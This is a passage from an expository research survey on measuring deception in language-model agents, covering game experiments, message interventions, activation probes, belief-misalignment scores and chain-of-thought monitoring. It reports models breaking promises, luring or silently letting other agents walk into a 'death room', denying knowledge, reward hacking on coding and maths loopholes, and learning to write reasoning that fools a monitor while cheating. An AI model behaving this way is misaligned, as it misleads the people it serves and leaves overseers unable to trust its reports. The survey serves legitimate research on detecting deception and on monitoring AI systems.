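An agent that always announced the opposite of its move would therefore break every promise and still score higher than the benevolent persona. The deceptive persona's low score comes from the small gap between 89% and 75%, and it would have been just as low if both rates had been near zero. An opponent who knew the rates would treat a promise as slight evidence of defection, since the chance of defection is 83% after a promise and 65% without one.

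Messages can also carry no information even when nothing in them is false. Buscemi and colleagues recorded one ten-round game in which agents could send only numbers. A selfish agent sent "5", the reward for defecting, in every round and defected in nine. Its cooperative partner sent a plain "3" before some cooperative moves and before both of its defections. Neither number was a claim that could be true or false.

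Speaker consistency can also miss a complete change in honesty. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the diner's dilemma, in which diners split the bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive meal. Groups that mixed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive meal in every round. In the first round, about 90% of their announcements were false promises to order the cheap one. Three rounds later, every announcement truthfully named the expensive meal. Because the action never varied, speaker consistency was zero before and after the change.

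Speaker consistency doesn't cover lies about the past either. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also count it as a lie when an agent blames a deliberate defection on the noise. The opponent can't check this excuse, and the agent's next move may not depend on whether it is true.

Apologies raise a similar difficulty, because an overseer would have to learn separately for each model what an apology predicts. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of identical models how a previous round had gone, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, then defected even when the opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both players had cooperated. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on some of its opponent's penalty. After a one-sided defection, apologies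 with this compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of the other two models.

### Removing the channel

Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran every pairing of personas 15 times with the message channel and 15 times without it. Because they controlled which agents could talk, the comparison tests the channel's causal effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the channel helped honest agents. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. The researchers also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful personas spread. Messages drove out the deceptive persona, which was a stable winner in 26% of simulations without them.

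This result reversed in a second game, a simplified four-agent version of Cleanup. In each round, an agent either harvests and splits the apples with the other harvesters, or cleans for no reward. At least two agents must clean in a typical round to keep the apples growing. Every agent reads the others' messages. The table shows average payoffs per round when one newcomer joins three residents with a different persona.

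| Group | Newcomer, no messages | Newcomer, messages | Each resident, no messages | Each resident, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive newcomer, benevolent residents | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Deceptive newcomer, neutral residents | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Neutral newcomer, benevolent residents | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |
| Benevolent newcomer, neutral residents | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 |

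Among benevolent residents, the channel nearly doubled the deceptive newcomer's payoff and lowered each resident's by 0.76 per round. The group's total payoff still rose, from 10.18 to 11.27, which illustrates why Noukhovitch and colleagues advise checking each player separately.

The deceptive agent had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The residents cleaned in 71–78% of rounds with messages, compared with 62–63% without. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a liar by defecting, but residents who stop cleaning also hurt one another, so they cannot punish only the liar.

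The newcomer's lies may not explain the whole difference, because removing the channel also silenced the residents. When no member was deceptive, messages lowered the group's total, which Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute to agents coordinating on too much cleaning. Some of the extra cleaning that benefited the deceptive newcomer may therefore have come from the residents' honest pledges to one another. Silencing only the newcomer would help to separate the effect of its lies from the effect of those pledges.

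The comparison is also coarse because the silent agents' prompts contained an extra sentence stating that they couldn't communicate. And once a message changes one move, every later round has a different history, so a difference between whole games can't be traced to any particular promise.

### Changing one message at a time

Another result in *When Agents Lie* shows why a finer test is needed. A single Llama 4 Maverick agent dining with four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Claude agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, and Llama ordered the cheap one. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama trusted the announcements, but it may simply order cheap meals whatever anyone says. In all-Llama groups, the players nearly always ordered the cheap meal even though the others had announced expensive ones. Giving Llama a different announcement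 at the same point in the same game would show whether the announcement affects its order.

Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, tested teams of four agents doing simulated office work. Three agents discussed a task with a requirement, such as a payment that needs approval, and one of them sent a recommendation to the fourth, the executor. The executor could check the requirement and then act, act without checking, or do nothing. Zhu saved each discussion and ran the executor with the real recommendation, with neutral filler in the same format, and with no message. A program then replayed the chosen action in one world where the requirement had been met and one where it hadn't. Each condition had 960 runs across 48 tasks and four models.

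| Message to the executor | Broke a rule when the requirement was unmet | Completed the task when it was met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 55.9% |
| Neutral filler | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| Real recommendation | 21.4% | 96.5% |

The content of the recommendation therefore raised the violation rate by 16.4 percentage points over filler. In a follow-up, Zhu sorted the recommendations by what they advised. When the advice was to act at once, the executor broke the rule in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 when filler replaced the same messages. When the advice was to check first, it broke the rule in none of 713 cases, compared with 39 with filler. The executors almost always followed the advice, so the average effect mainly reflects how often the advice was bad. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting at once, and it broke the rule equally rarely with real messages and with filler. Because each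 model read its own messages, this doesn't show whether Claude would have resisted bad advice.

The measured effect of a message depends on what replaces it. The real recommendation added 20.3 points compared with no message, but part of that gain came from receiving any text in that format. Zhang and Emu found a larger effect of this kind on competition mathematics problems, where messages raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points and messages about a different problem raised it by 8.33.

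These tests need extra runs because the models' responses are partly random. When Zhu reran 192 executors on identical prompts, 14 (7.3%) did not choose the same action every time. Deleting the real message eliminated 209 of 218 violations but produced 31 new ones, for a net reduction of 178. Counting only the violations that disappeared would have overstated the effect. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which rewrites one speaker's language in replays of a social-deduction game, had the same problem. The model could answer the same prompt differently even at its most deterministic setting, so the experimenters ran two unaltered replays for every speaker on every day of the game. They chose not to rewrite the language of everyone except one speaker, because that would have added too much noise and cost.

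Testing every message in a single game takes many model calls. If an agent cooperates about half the time, estimating the effect of one message with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 200 samples with the message and 200 with its replacement. A 30-round game between two players has 58 messages that someone reads before moving, so testing them all would take about 23,000 calls. Pooling many decisions, as Zhu did, takes far fewer calls but gives only an average. Lorè and colleagues avoided sampling by reading the action probabilities directly from the model, which requires a model that exposes them.

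Averages can also hide how much listeners respond. Lorè and colleagues inserted either a message about mutual benefit or a selfish message after each of the partner's two possible moves. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the selfish message raised the expected rate of switching between actions by 11.9 points after one move and lowered it by 24.3 points after the other. The model seems to have interpreted the message differently depending on its partner's last move.

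Deleting a single message may have no effect even when the listener relies on its content, because another message may repeat it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) therefore deletes groups of messages as well as single ones, and draws ten new responses from the deciding agent each time. It treats the results as evidence about one decision in one context, not as proof that every deleted message was indispensable.

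Playing each altered game to the end shows more of the consequences but is harder to interpret. *MafiaScope* (2026) replaces one player's utterance in the party game Mafia with 19 alternatives and lets the game continue from each. In one example, the villagers lost after the original utterance but won in 3 of the 20 versions. The replaced text included the player's vote, so the vote might have caused the difference, rather than the words. Chance could also explain a few different endings.

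All these interventions measure influence. The coordinators in Zhu's experiment may have believed their bad advice, and the violations would have been the same either way. To measure the harm done by a lie, an experimenter would need to replace a false promise with a true one and compare what the listener earned in each case.

### Looking inside the sender

Neither message statistics nor interventions reveal what a sender believed, so some researchers look for evidence in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads and writes. They train probes on these numbers, as Lowe and colleagues did with their listeners.

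Tirapongprasert and colleagues applied a probe to 1,261 rounds in which the deceptive persona promised to cooperate. In 25 of these, it had chosen to cooperate, but the noise turned its move into a defection. In the rest, it had planned to defect. The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe scored 1.00, a classifier using the text of the messages scored 0.65, and one using word counts from the agent's private reasoning scored 0.50. The researchers conclude that the model represented its deceptive intent internally without revealing it in its reasoning.

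The probe's perfect score does not necessarily show that it can detect lies. The probe read the activations at the word with which the agent declared its move, before the noise, and the label it had to predict was that same move. It could therefore have scored perfectly by detecting whether the model was writing "Cooperate" or "Defect", and the agent had not yet written its message. The prompt for the message then included the move the agent had "already decided" on, so anyone with the logs could have found most of the lies by comparing that line with the promise.

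If that line showed the move after the noise was applied, it is doubtful that the agent was honest even in the 25 accidents, because it would have promised to cooperate after reading that it had decided to defect.

The result for private reasoning has other weaknesses. It rests on only 25 accidents, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.65, and counting words is a crude way to analyze an argument. Prompts also affect how much agents reveal. In *When Agents Lie*, the prompt asked each agent to plan privately what it would do and what it would say. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches appeared in these plans beforehand. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned announcements to nine models instead of letting them write their own. The models departed from these announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Most models usually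 did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise, perhaps because they had not made the promises themselves.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for probes by testing one on lies and honest answers with identical wording. The test used two models that had been altered by separate training for research purposes. Both deny having a hidden goal, but one of them has it. The researchers removed the models' reasoning, so nothing in the text could distinguish the lie from the honest answer. Their probe, trained on a broad collection of 163,016 other transcripts, distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Joint statistics of states and messages couldn't make this kind of distinction between the two senders in the first section, one with a faulty sensor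 and one that misreported.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that simple probes detected deceptive answers with 70–80% accuracy in models above 7 billion parameters, but no better than chance in a model with 1.5 billion. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to use probes on models with hidden goals failed. *AgentDecept* (2026) cites evidence that performance varies with the setting and the type of lie, and warns against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs.

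Hollinsworth and colleagues also limit their target to statements that the model believes are false. This excludes Mary's true but misleading answer about Valentino, as well as promises that an agent meant to keep when it made them but later broke. Such promises may be common in some games. In a game from *When Agents Lie* where one player must take a loss for the whole group, GPT-5.2's private plan had already marked as false only 4.5% of the announcements it broke.

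## Measuring what a listener comes to believe in dialogue

Mary's answer about Valentino was true, so even a perfect detector of false statements would not flag it, but it left John with a false belief. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of deception with belief misalignment, which scores a conversation by how far it moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth.

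### How the score works

In one of their tasks, a seller describes a house with five features, each true or false: whether it is big, has a garage, and so on. Write the truth as φ, a list of ones and zeros, and the listener's beliefs after the sender's t-th message as bₜ. The distance ‖φ − bₜ‖₁ adds up the gaps between the two lists. With yes-or-no beliefs, it is simply the number of features the listener has wrong. If the sender writes n messages, belief misalignment is

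R = (1/n) ( ‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁ )

A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth. In one example, a buyer starts out wrong about two features and is wrong about none after three honest messages, which gives a score of (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67.

Comparing beliefs with the truth after every message and averaging the changes gives the same result as comparing them only at the start and end, because the intermediate distances cancel. A lie that the sender corrects before the end therefore adds nothing to the score. Dividing by n, the number of messages, also makes the score a rate per message, so a lie about one feature scores 1 in a one-message conversation and 0.1 in a ten-message conversation.

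Abdulhai and colleagues measure the listener's beliefs by asking a language model for its best guess about each feature, as a single integer. This integer may stay the same even when the listener's confidence rises from 60% to 90%. The paper is also inconsistent about which model answers. One passage describes a separate model that has the listener's private information, while another describes the judge, which also has the true facts. Having those facts might lead the judge to overestimate what the listener knows.

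The experiments covered about 24,000 dialogues between language models. Besides the house seller, the senders were a nutritionist advising a tired patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and a negotiator dividing books, hats and balls. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deception, and Abdulhai and colleagues compared these ratings with five measures:

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
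|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that the judge says contain false information | 0.61 |
| Deceptive regret | Average size of the changes in the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | Average change in the listener's distance from the truth | 0.79 |

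Belief misalignment ranked first, but its lead over deceptive regret is small for a sample of 60 dialogues. With that many dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. Deceptive regret's strong result is also odd, because the measure rises just as much when an honest sender corrects a listener's mistakes.

### What the scores mean, and training on them

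The published scores are easy to misread because they are normalised to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in the housing task range from about −1 to 0.5. If the normalisation rescaled this range linearly, a raw score of 0, meaning no change, would become 0.67, and the task's average score of 0.42 would mean that buyers usually ended up closer to the truth. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of turns without being instructed to, matches the average deception count across the four tasks, so it appears to rest on a judge's verdicts about single messages rather than on the listener's beliefs.

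In the housing task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored as more deceptive when its prompt told it to be honest (0.75) than when its prompt told it to lie (0.47). This result is a reason for caution about using the score to measure honesty. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie, and that the honest seller overcompensated with caveats. But the score may also reflect factors that have little to do with honesty, such as conversation length. A seller who corrects two mistakes in two messages gets a raw score of −1, while one who takes ten messages to correct the same mistakes gets −0.2 and so looks more deceptive.

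Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reduce the score in the housing task. The reward came at the end of each conversation, so the training could discourage misleading impressions that built up over several messages.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
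| Reinforcement learning with REINFORCE | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO, another standard algorithm | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best result is a 77.6% reduction in the normalised score, but that percentage depends on where the scale sets zero. Task reward fell by about a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant loss, but imitation halved the score with almost no loss of task reward. The same measure served as both training reward and test, so the seller may partly have learned to score well with the model that estimates the buyer's beliefs. Human ratings of the trained seller's conversations would be better evidence.

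### A true statement that misleads

Abdulhai and colleagues imagine a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer wrongly infers that it also has many bedrooms. With a few invented numbers, this case shows how belief misalignment differs from mutual information.

Suppose every house on the seller's list has many bathrooms, and half also have many bedrooms. The seller mentions the bedrooms if there are many and the bathrooms otherwise. The buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the house has many bedrooms, and assumes that 90% of houses with many bathrooms also have many bedrooms.

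| | House with many bedrooms | House with few bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's statement | "Many bedrooms" | "Many bathrooms" |
| Buyer's probability of many bedrooms afterwards | 1 | 0.9 |
| Distance from the truth, before and after | 0.5, then 0 | 0.5, then 0.9 |
| Belief misalignment about bedrooms | −0.5 | +0.4 |

Every statement is true, so the seller is 100% reliable. Each statement also identifies the kind of house, so it carries 1 bit about the bedrooms, the most possible. A buyer who knew the seller's habit would infer few bedrooms from "many bathrooms", but this buyer infers many. Mutual information depends on what an ideal reader could infer from the message, while belief misalignment depends on what this buyer did infer. However, the average belief misalignment over both kinds of house is −0.05, which would suggest a mildly helpful seller.

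A lie can also improve a listener's beliefs. If a seller calls a small house with many bedrooms big, the buyer may correctly infer that it has many bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues left such links between features out of their experiments because human annotators would find them hard to judge. The agreement with human ratings therefore doesn't show how well the score handles such cases.

### Leaving a false belief alone

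One of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples suggests that belief misalignment does not capture deception by omission, although they say it does. A charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and has no passionate team. They attribute the score of 0.25 to these omissions. But the donor held both false beliefs before the conversation, so they add nothing to a score based on change. The 0.25 comes from the donor starting to believe that the charity had high costs and ceasing to believe in the Kenyan kitchen. The second change looks like an error in reading the donor's beliefs, since the worker mentioned the kitchen in message after message.

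In another example, a sales agent answers a question about a touchscreen by praising the laptop's responsive panel. The customer ends up wrong about three of five features, and the paper gives that share, 0.6, as the score. The formula would divide by the agent's seven messages, so it could give at most 3/7, or 0.43. The final error includes uncorrected beliefs, but it also counts mistakes against the sender that the sender may have had no chance to correct.

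One can instead compare the listener's final beliefs with what the same listener would have believed after full disclosure, much as Sobel compares a message with the others available. The table shows this comparison for one feature and one message, with a listener who believes what it hears.

| Listener's belief at the start | What the sender does | Change from the start | Compared with full disclosure |
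|---|---|---|---|
| False | Corrects it | −1 | 0 |
| False | Says nothing | 0 | +1 |
| False | Confirms it with a lie | 0 | +1 |
| True | Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| True | Lies | +1 | +1 |

Full disclosure is the better standard for omissions, but it requires a rule about which facts the sender must tell the listener. In *Trilemma* (2026), an agent acts for an employee, Alice, who doesn't want a task because of harassment. The study counts even saying that her reason is working with a colleague, Bob, as a disclosure of personal information. It measures deception separately, including false impressions created by framing or omission. An agent that doesn't mention the harassment may be protecting Alice rather than deceiving anyone.

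### Silence in Four Bridges

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game in which an agent can let others come to harm without saying anything false. Four language-model agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room, 1 point each to two agents, and nothing to three or more. An agent that chooses the fourth, the death room, loses 1 point. One agent learns which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents exchange messages for 35 seconds and then vote for their rooms. The informed agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximise its score but none to deceive.

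Three judge models label each message without knowing the sender's role or which room is deadly. A program combines these labels with the game record, using fixed rules about how clearly the informed agent disclosed the danger and whether it acted deceptively. Eight frontier models each played the informed agent in 49 games, with these totals:

| Category | What the informed agent did | Games |
|---|---|---|
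| Disclosed | Named the death room | 43 |
| Hinted | Called the room risky | 24 |
| Redirected | Steered others away without giving a reason | 13 |
| Lured | Proposed the death room to another agent | 159 |
| Withheld | Stayed silent, or endorsed a plan that sent someone there | 122 |
| Bluffed | Offered to take the death room, then chose another | 3 |
| Misled | Made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge | 1 |
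| Mixed | Behaved both honestly and deceptively | 27 |

Casey and colleagues count luring, withholding, bluffing and misleading as deceptive, which gives a deception rate of 73%. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In one game, Claude Opus 5 claimed a food room and suggested that the others take one of the remaining rooms each, which sent one of them to the death room. A fact-checker would find nothing false in that suggestion. On a sample of 24 games, human annotators agreed with the program's category 85% of the time on average.

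Belief misalignment might do no better here. The uninformed agents start by thinking any of the four rooms could be deadly, and silence doesn't change that. A suggested split shouldn't change it much either, because they have no reason to think the proposer knows more than they do. The coding detects the deception because it uses what the sender knew. But it also depends on the assumption that the sender owed the others a warning or some other help, which is debatable when the prompt describes the knowledge as private and every agent is playing for points. Luring is harder to excuse than silence, and it accounts for more than half of the deceptive games.

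In a variation, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew the death room. The number of honest games rose from about 80 to 229. The number with misleading statements also rose, from 1 to 42, nearly always because the informed agent denied having the information. Most of the models had become far more honest, but someone who counted only false statements would have concluded that honesty had collapsed.

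The listeners' outcomes were also a poor guide to the sender's honesty. In the original game, at least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 81% of games in which the informed agent named it, and in 95% of the other games. Many agents doubted the warnings. Those who voiced doubts entered the death room 44% of the time, and the rest did so 21% of the time. When everyone knew that someone was informed, an agent entered the death room in only 1 of the 229 honest games.

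The wording of a warning may also affect whether listeners believe it. Casey and colleagues applied two honesty interventions to Qwen3.6-27B, and these reduced its deception rate from 86% to 0% and 6%. The first made the model's warnings longer, and only 4% of listeners who received one doubted it. The second produced terse warnings, which 37% of listeners doubted, and someone still entered the death room in 22% of games.

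### Vague talk in Among Us

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for deception in the wording of messages. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us, the game of hidden imposters that Sarkar and colleagues also used, with copies of Llama 3.2 as players. Google's Gemini sorted the deceptive statements by type. Equivocation (vague or noncommittal talk that misleads) made up 91.2%, falsification 2.2%, and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to classify.

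None of these types significantly predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (correlation 0.57), and Milkowski and Weninger interpret it as a response to suspicion. But game length could also explain the correlation, because longer games have more meetings, and so more ejections and more talk of every kind.

The tiny share for concealment may reflect the method more than the players' behavior. An imposter who says it finished its tasks quickly is concealing a killing only if one occurred, and no one can tell from the sentence alone whether it did. Casey and colleagues, whose rules used the game record, found withholding in 31% of games. Wording can also make an innocent player look deceptive. Milkowski and Weninger chart equivocation for crewmates as well as imposters, but a vague crewmate may have seen nothing. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a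 random sample of 50 statements, but at these rates the sample would contain about one falsification and probably no concealment.

Win rates are also an imprecise test of whether vagueness works, since the number of imposters strongly affected who won. Asking each crewmate before and after every statement whom it suspected, as Sarkar and colleagues did, would show whether equivocation diverted suspicion even in games the imposter lost.

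### Whose beliefs to measure

Abdulhai and colleagues' listeners were language models whose prompts gave them no reason to suspect deception, and people may respond differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found the simulations excessively cooperative. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Neither study was about deception, but an overly cooperative listener could make a misleading sender look more effective than it would be with people.

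Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people directly. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief on a slider, talked to a model and rated their belief again. Those the model had tried to convince then had a corrective conversation and gave a third rating. A slider records changes in confidence that a yes-or-no answer would miss, and because participants started out unsure, their belief could rise or fall. When the listener in a real system is a language model, an overseer can question a copy of it without disturbing the conversation, though the copy's answers may not match the beliefs that guide its actions.

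A sender's score is the change in the listener's error, so it depends on the listener's starting beliefs even if the error is measured perfectly. An honest sender can score no better than zero with a listener who has no false beliefs, because that listener's error can only increase, but the same sender would score well below zero with a badly misinformed listener. Comparing senders therefore requires listeners with the same starting beliefs. Reporting the starting and final errors separately would also give more information than reporting only the difference.

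### Honest mistakes

Like mutual information, belief misalignment doesn't depend on what the sender believed, so it can't distinguish a liar from an honest sender with a faulty sensor. This matters less in Abdulhai and colleagues' tasks, where the prompt gave the sender the facts. An overseer who only wants to protect listeners might not need the distinction either, since a false belief can do the same harm whatever caused it. But the distinction matters for correcting the sender, because training it to be more honest would not repair its sensor.

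*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tries to avoid counting mistakes as deception. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, puts 18 models in the role of a customer-service agent whose employer would profit by denying customers what they are owed. Before each conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund. Its later statements count towards the deception rate only if it answers correctly. Another model plays the customer and starts with high, medium or low trust in the agent, which affects how readily it checks the agent's claims.

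The benchmark separately reports how often the agent lies and how often its lies succeed, so a gullible customer need not make an agent look more dishonest. But measuring lies this way again depends on the content of messages, because an agent counts as lying only if a judge can quote a false claim. The judge also records whether the agent disclosed what the customer was owed, which gives some evidence about omissions.

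A correct answer beforehand doesn't guarantee that the model still believes it during the conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a test in which a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini kept up this identity so persistently that the prompt seemed to have changed its belief rather than made it lie. The objection is weaker for KnownLieBench, because the agent can still consult the policy and the customer's record throughout the conversation, and an incentive to deny a refund gives it no new reason to think the customer isn't owed one.

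## A monitor reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. When a model is misleading someone, this text may show what the model believes, while the answer alone does not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go undetected and that the method may be fragile.

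A chain of thought is an unusual message because the model that writes it is also its intended reader, using the text as it works towards an answer. The monitor, usually another language model, reads the same text as a third party. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well an observer can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

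### What the reasoning reveals about the output

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) describe the monitor's task with four variables. X is the prompt, Z is the written reasoning and O is the output. Y is whatever the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The model writes Z after reading X and then produces O from both. The monitor sees X and Z and has to guess Y.

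Their central quantity is I(O; Z | X), the mutual information between the output O and the reasoning Z for a given prompt X, averaged over prompts. Without conditioning on X, the measure would be misleading, because a prompt about chess produces both reasoning and an answer about chess, so the two would be related even if the model ignored its reasoning.

If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, this information splits into two parts:

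I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part is what the reasoning reveals about Y, and the second is what it reveals about everything else in the output. To derive this, expand the information that Z gives about O and Y together, in both possible orders:

I(O, Y; Z | X) = I(O; Z | X) + I(Y; Z | O, X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The term I(Y; Z | O, X) is zero because the reasoning adds no information about Y for someone who knows the prompt and the output.

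Anwar, Bakker and colleagues define the monitor's gain, δ, as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the reasoning, minus that of the best one that sees only the prompt. They prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

with the information in nats. If I(O; Z | X) is zero, both of its parts must be zero, since neither can be negative, and so δ is zero as well. A monitor can therefore gain only if the reasoning carries some information about the output. That isn't enough, though, because all of the information may be about something other than Y.

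Suppose a model answers a coding task with one of four equally likely programs. Each program is either genuine or a cheat and uses either a "for" loop or a "while" loop.

| What the reasoning states | Information about the program | Information about cheating | Accuracy of the best possible monitor | Accuracy of a monitor that believes the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kind of loop | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
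| Only whether the program cheats | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| Both, truthfully | 2 bits | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| The true loop, and the opposite of the truth about cheating | 2 bits | 1 bit | 100% | 0% |

Like the habitual liar's lies in the two-state game, the lie in the last row removes no information, because the best possible monitor knows the model's habits and can reverse the lie.

A model's reasoning may convey information about cheating without making a monitor more accurate. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks, and the chance of cheating is 10% after one style of reasoning and 40% after another. The style conveys 0.09 bits about cheating, but "no cheating" is still the best guess in both cases, so accuracy stays at 80%. An overseer with time to inspect only a few programs would still benefit from starting with the 40% group, so accuracy is a rather crude measure of how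 useful the reasoning is.

The upper limit on δ is also loose. For a yes-or-no attribute, a monitor that sees only the prompt can be right at least half the time, so the gain can't exceed 50 percentage points. The formula's limit already reaches 50 points when the information is 0.125 nats (0.18 bits).

For detecting dishonesty, a more serious limitation is the assumption that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when the monitor is looking for a property of the model itself, such as awareness of its situation. Honesty is such a property, because a mistaken model and a lying one can give the same false answer. Detecting dishonesty doesn't require the reasoning to carry information about the output. If a model always gives the same false answer to a certain prompt, I(O; Z | X) is zero for that prompt, but its reasoning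 might still show whether it believes the answer.

### Why real monitors do worse

A real monitor doesn't know the model's habits exactly. In effect, it predicts which output will follow from the reasoning, using its own probabilities q in place of the model's true probabilities π. It then judges whether such an output would count as cheating, using its own standard v in place of the correct standard g. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most the sum of two terms:

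E D_KL[ π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z) ] + E D_KL[ g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O) ]

They call the first term the information gap. It has the same form as a frozen decoder's penalty for using an old code. In the last row of the table, a monitor that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the literal meaning of the text can assign at most 0.1 to the actual program, so its information gap is at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

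The second term, the elicitation error, measures how inaccurately the monitor would judge an output it could see in full. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect this term to matter more for current models. They cite cases in which misleading justifications distracted monitors and others in which monitors followed planted instructions.

One way to remove the information gap is to use a copy of the model as its own monitor, since the copy's predictions match the model's behaviour by construction. This supports an earlier finding, also cited in the paper, that a model trained to hide its reasoning is best monitored by itself. But the theorem covers only what the copy can predict. An overseer would also have to trust the copy to report its conclusions, which is hard to justify if the model is being monitored because it may be dishonest.

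### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Because the information depends on how the model writes, training can change it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues add a reward for reasoning that makes the model's output predictable. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by its own output. The score for output i is

Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log [ (1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ | zₖ, x) ]

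The score compares an output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all 16 chains of reasoning. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15 chains, the average is 0.097 and the score is about 3 bits. If the output is equally likely after every chain, the score is zero. The reward also adjusts for the output's length and has an upper limit. It doesn't require anyone to label which outputs cheat.

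The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters from the Qwen family, in three settings with a deliberate loophole:

- In Python programming, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see. A hidden third test exposed programs that merely hard-coded the expected answers.
- In mathematics, any negative number earned the same reward as the correct answer to a hard problem.
- In the third setting, the model translated theorems into the proof-checking language Lean. The reward required only that the translation compile, so a statement with no real content would do.

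Anwar, Bakker and colleagues first trained the Python model on examples of cheating, and their mathematics prompt hinted at the loophole, so the results don't show how often models would find such loopholes unaided.

In mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when training rewarded only the task and did nothing to discourage candid reasoning. The models came to write steps that looked genuine, some of them correct, and then gave an output that used the loophole.

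Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made matters worse in all three settings. The Python model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to cheating.

The information reward largely prevented this, even with the monitor's reward still in place. The Python model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and the Lean model cheated less but did not stop. In Python and mathematics, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the training used correct labels for cheating.

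Another language model rated the final reasoning for coverage, meaning how completely it explained the output, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Training reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

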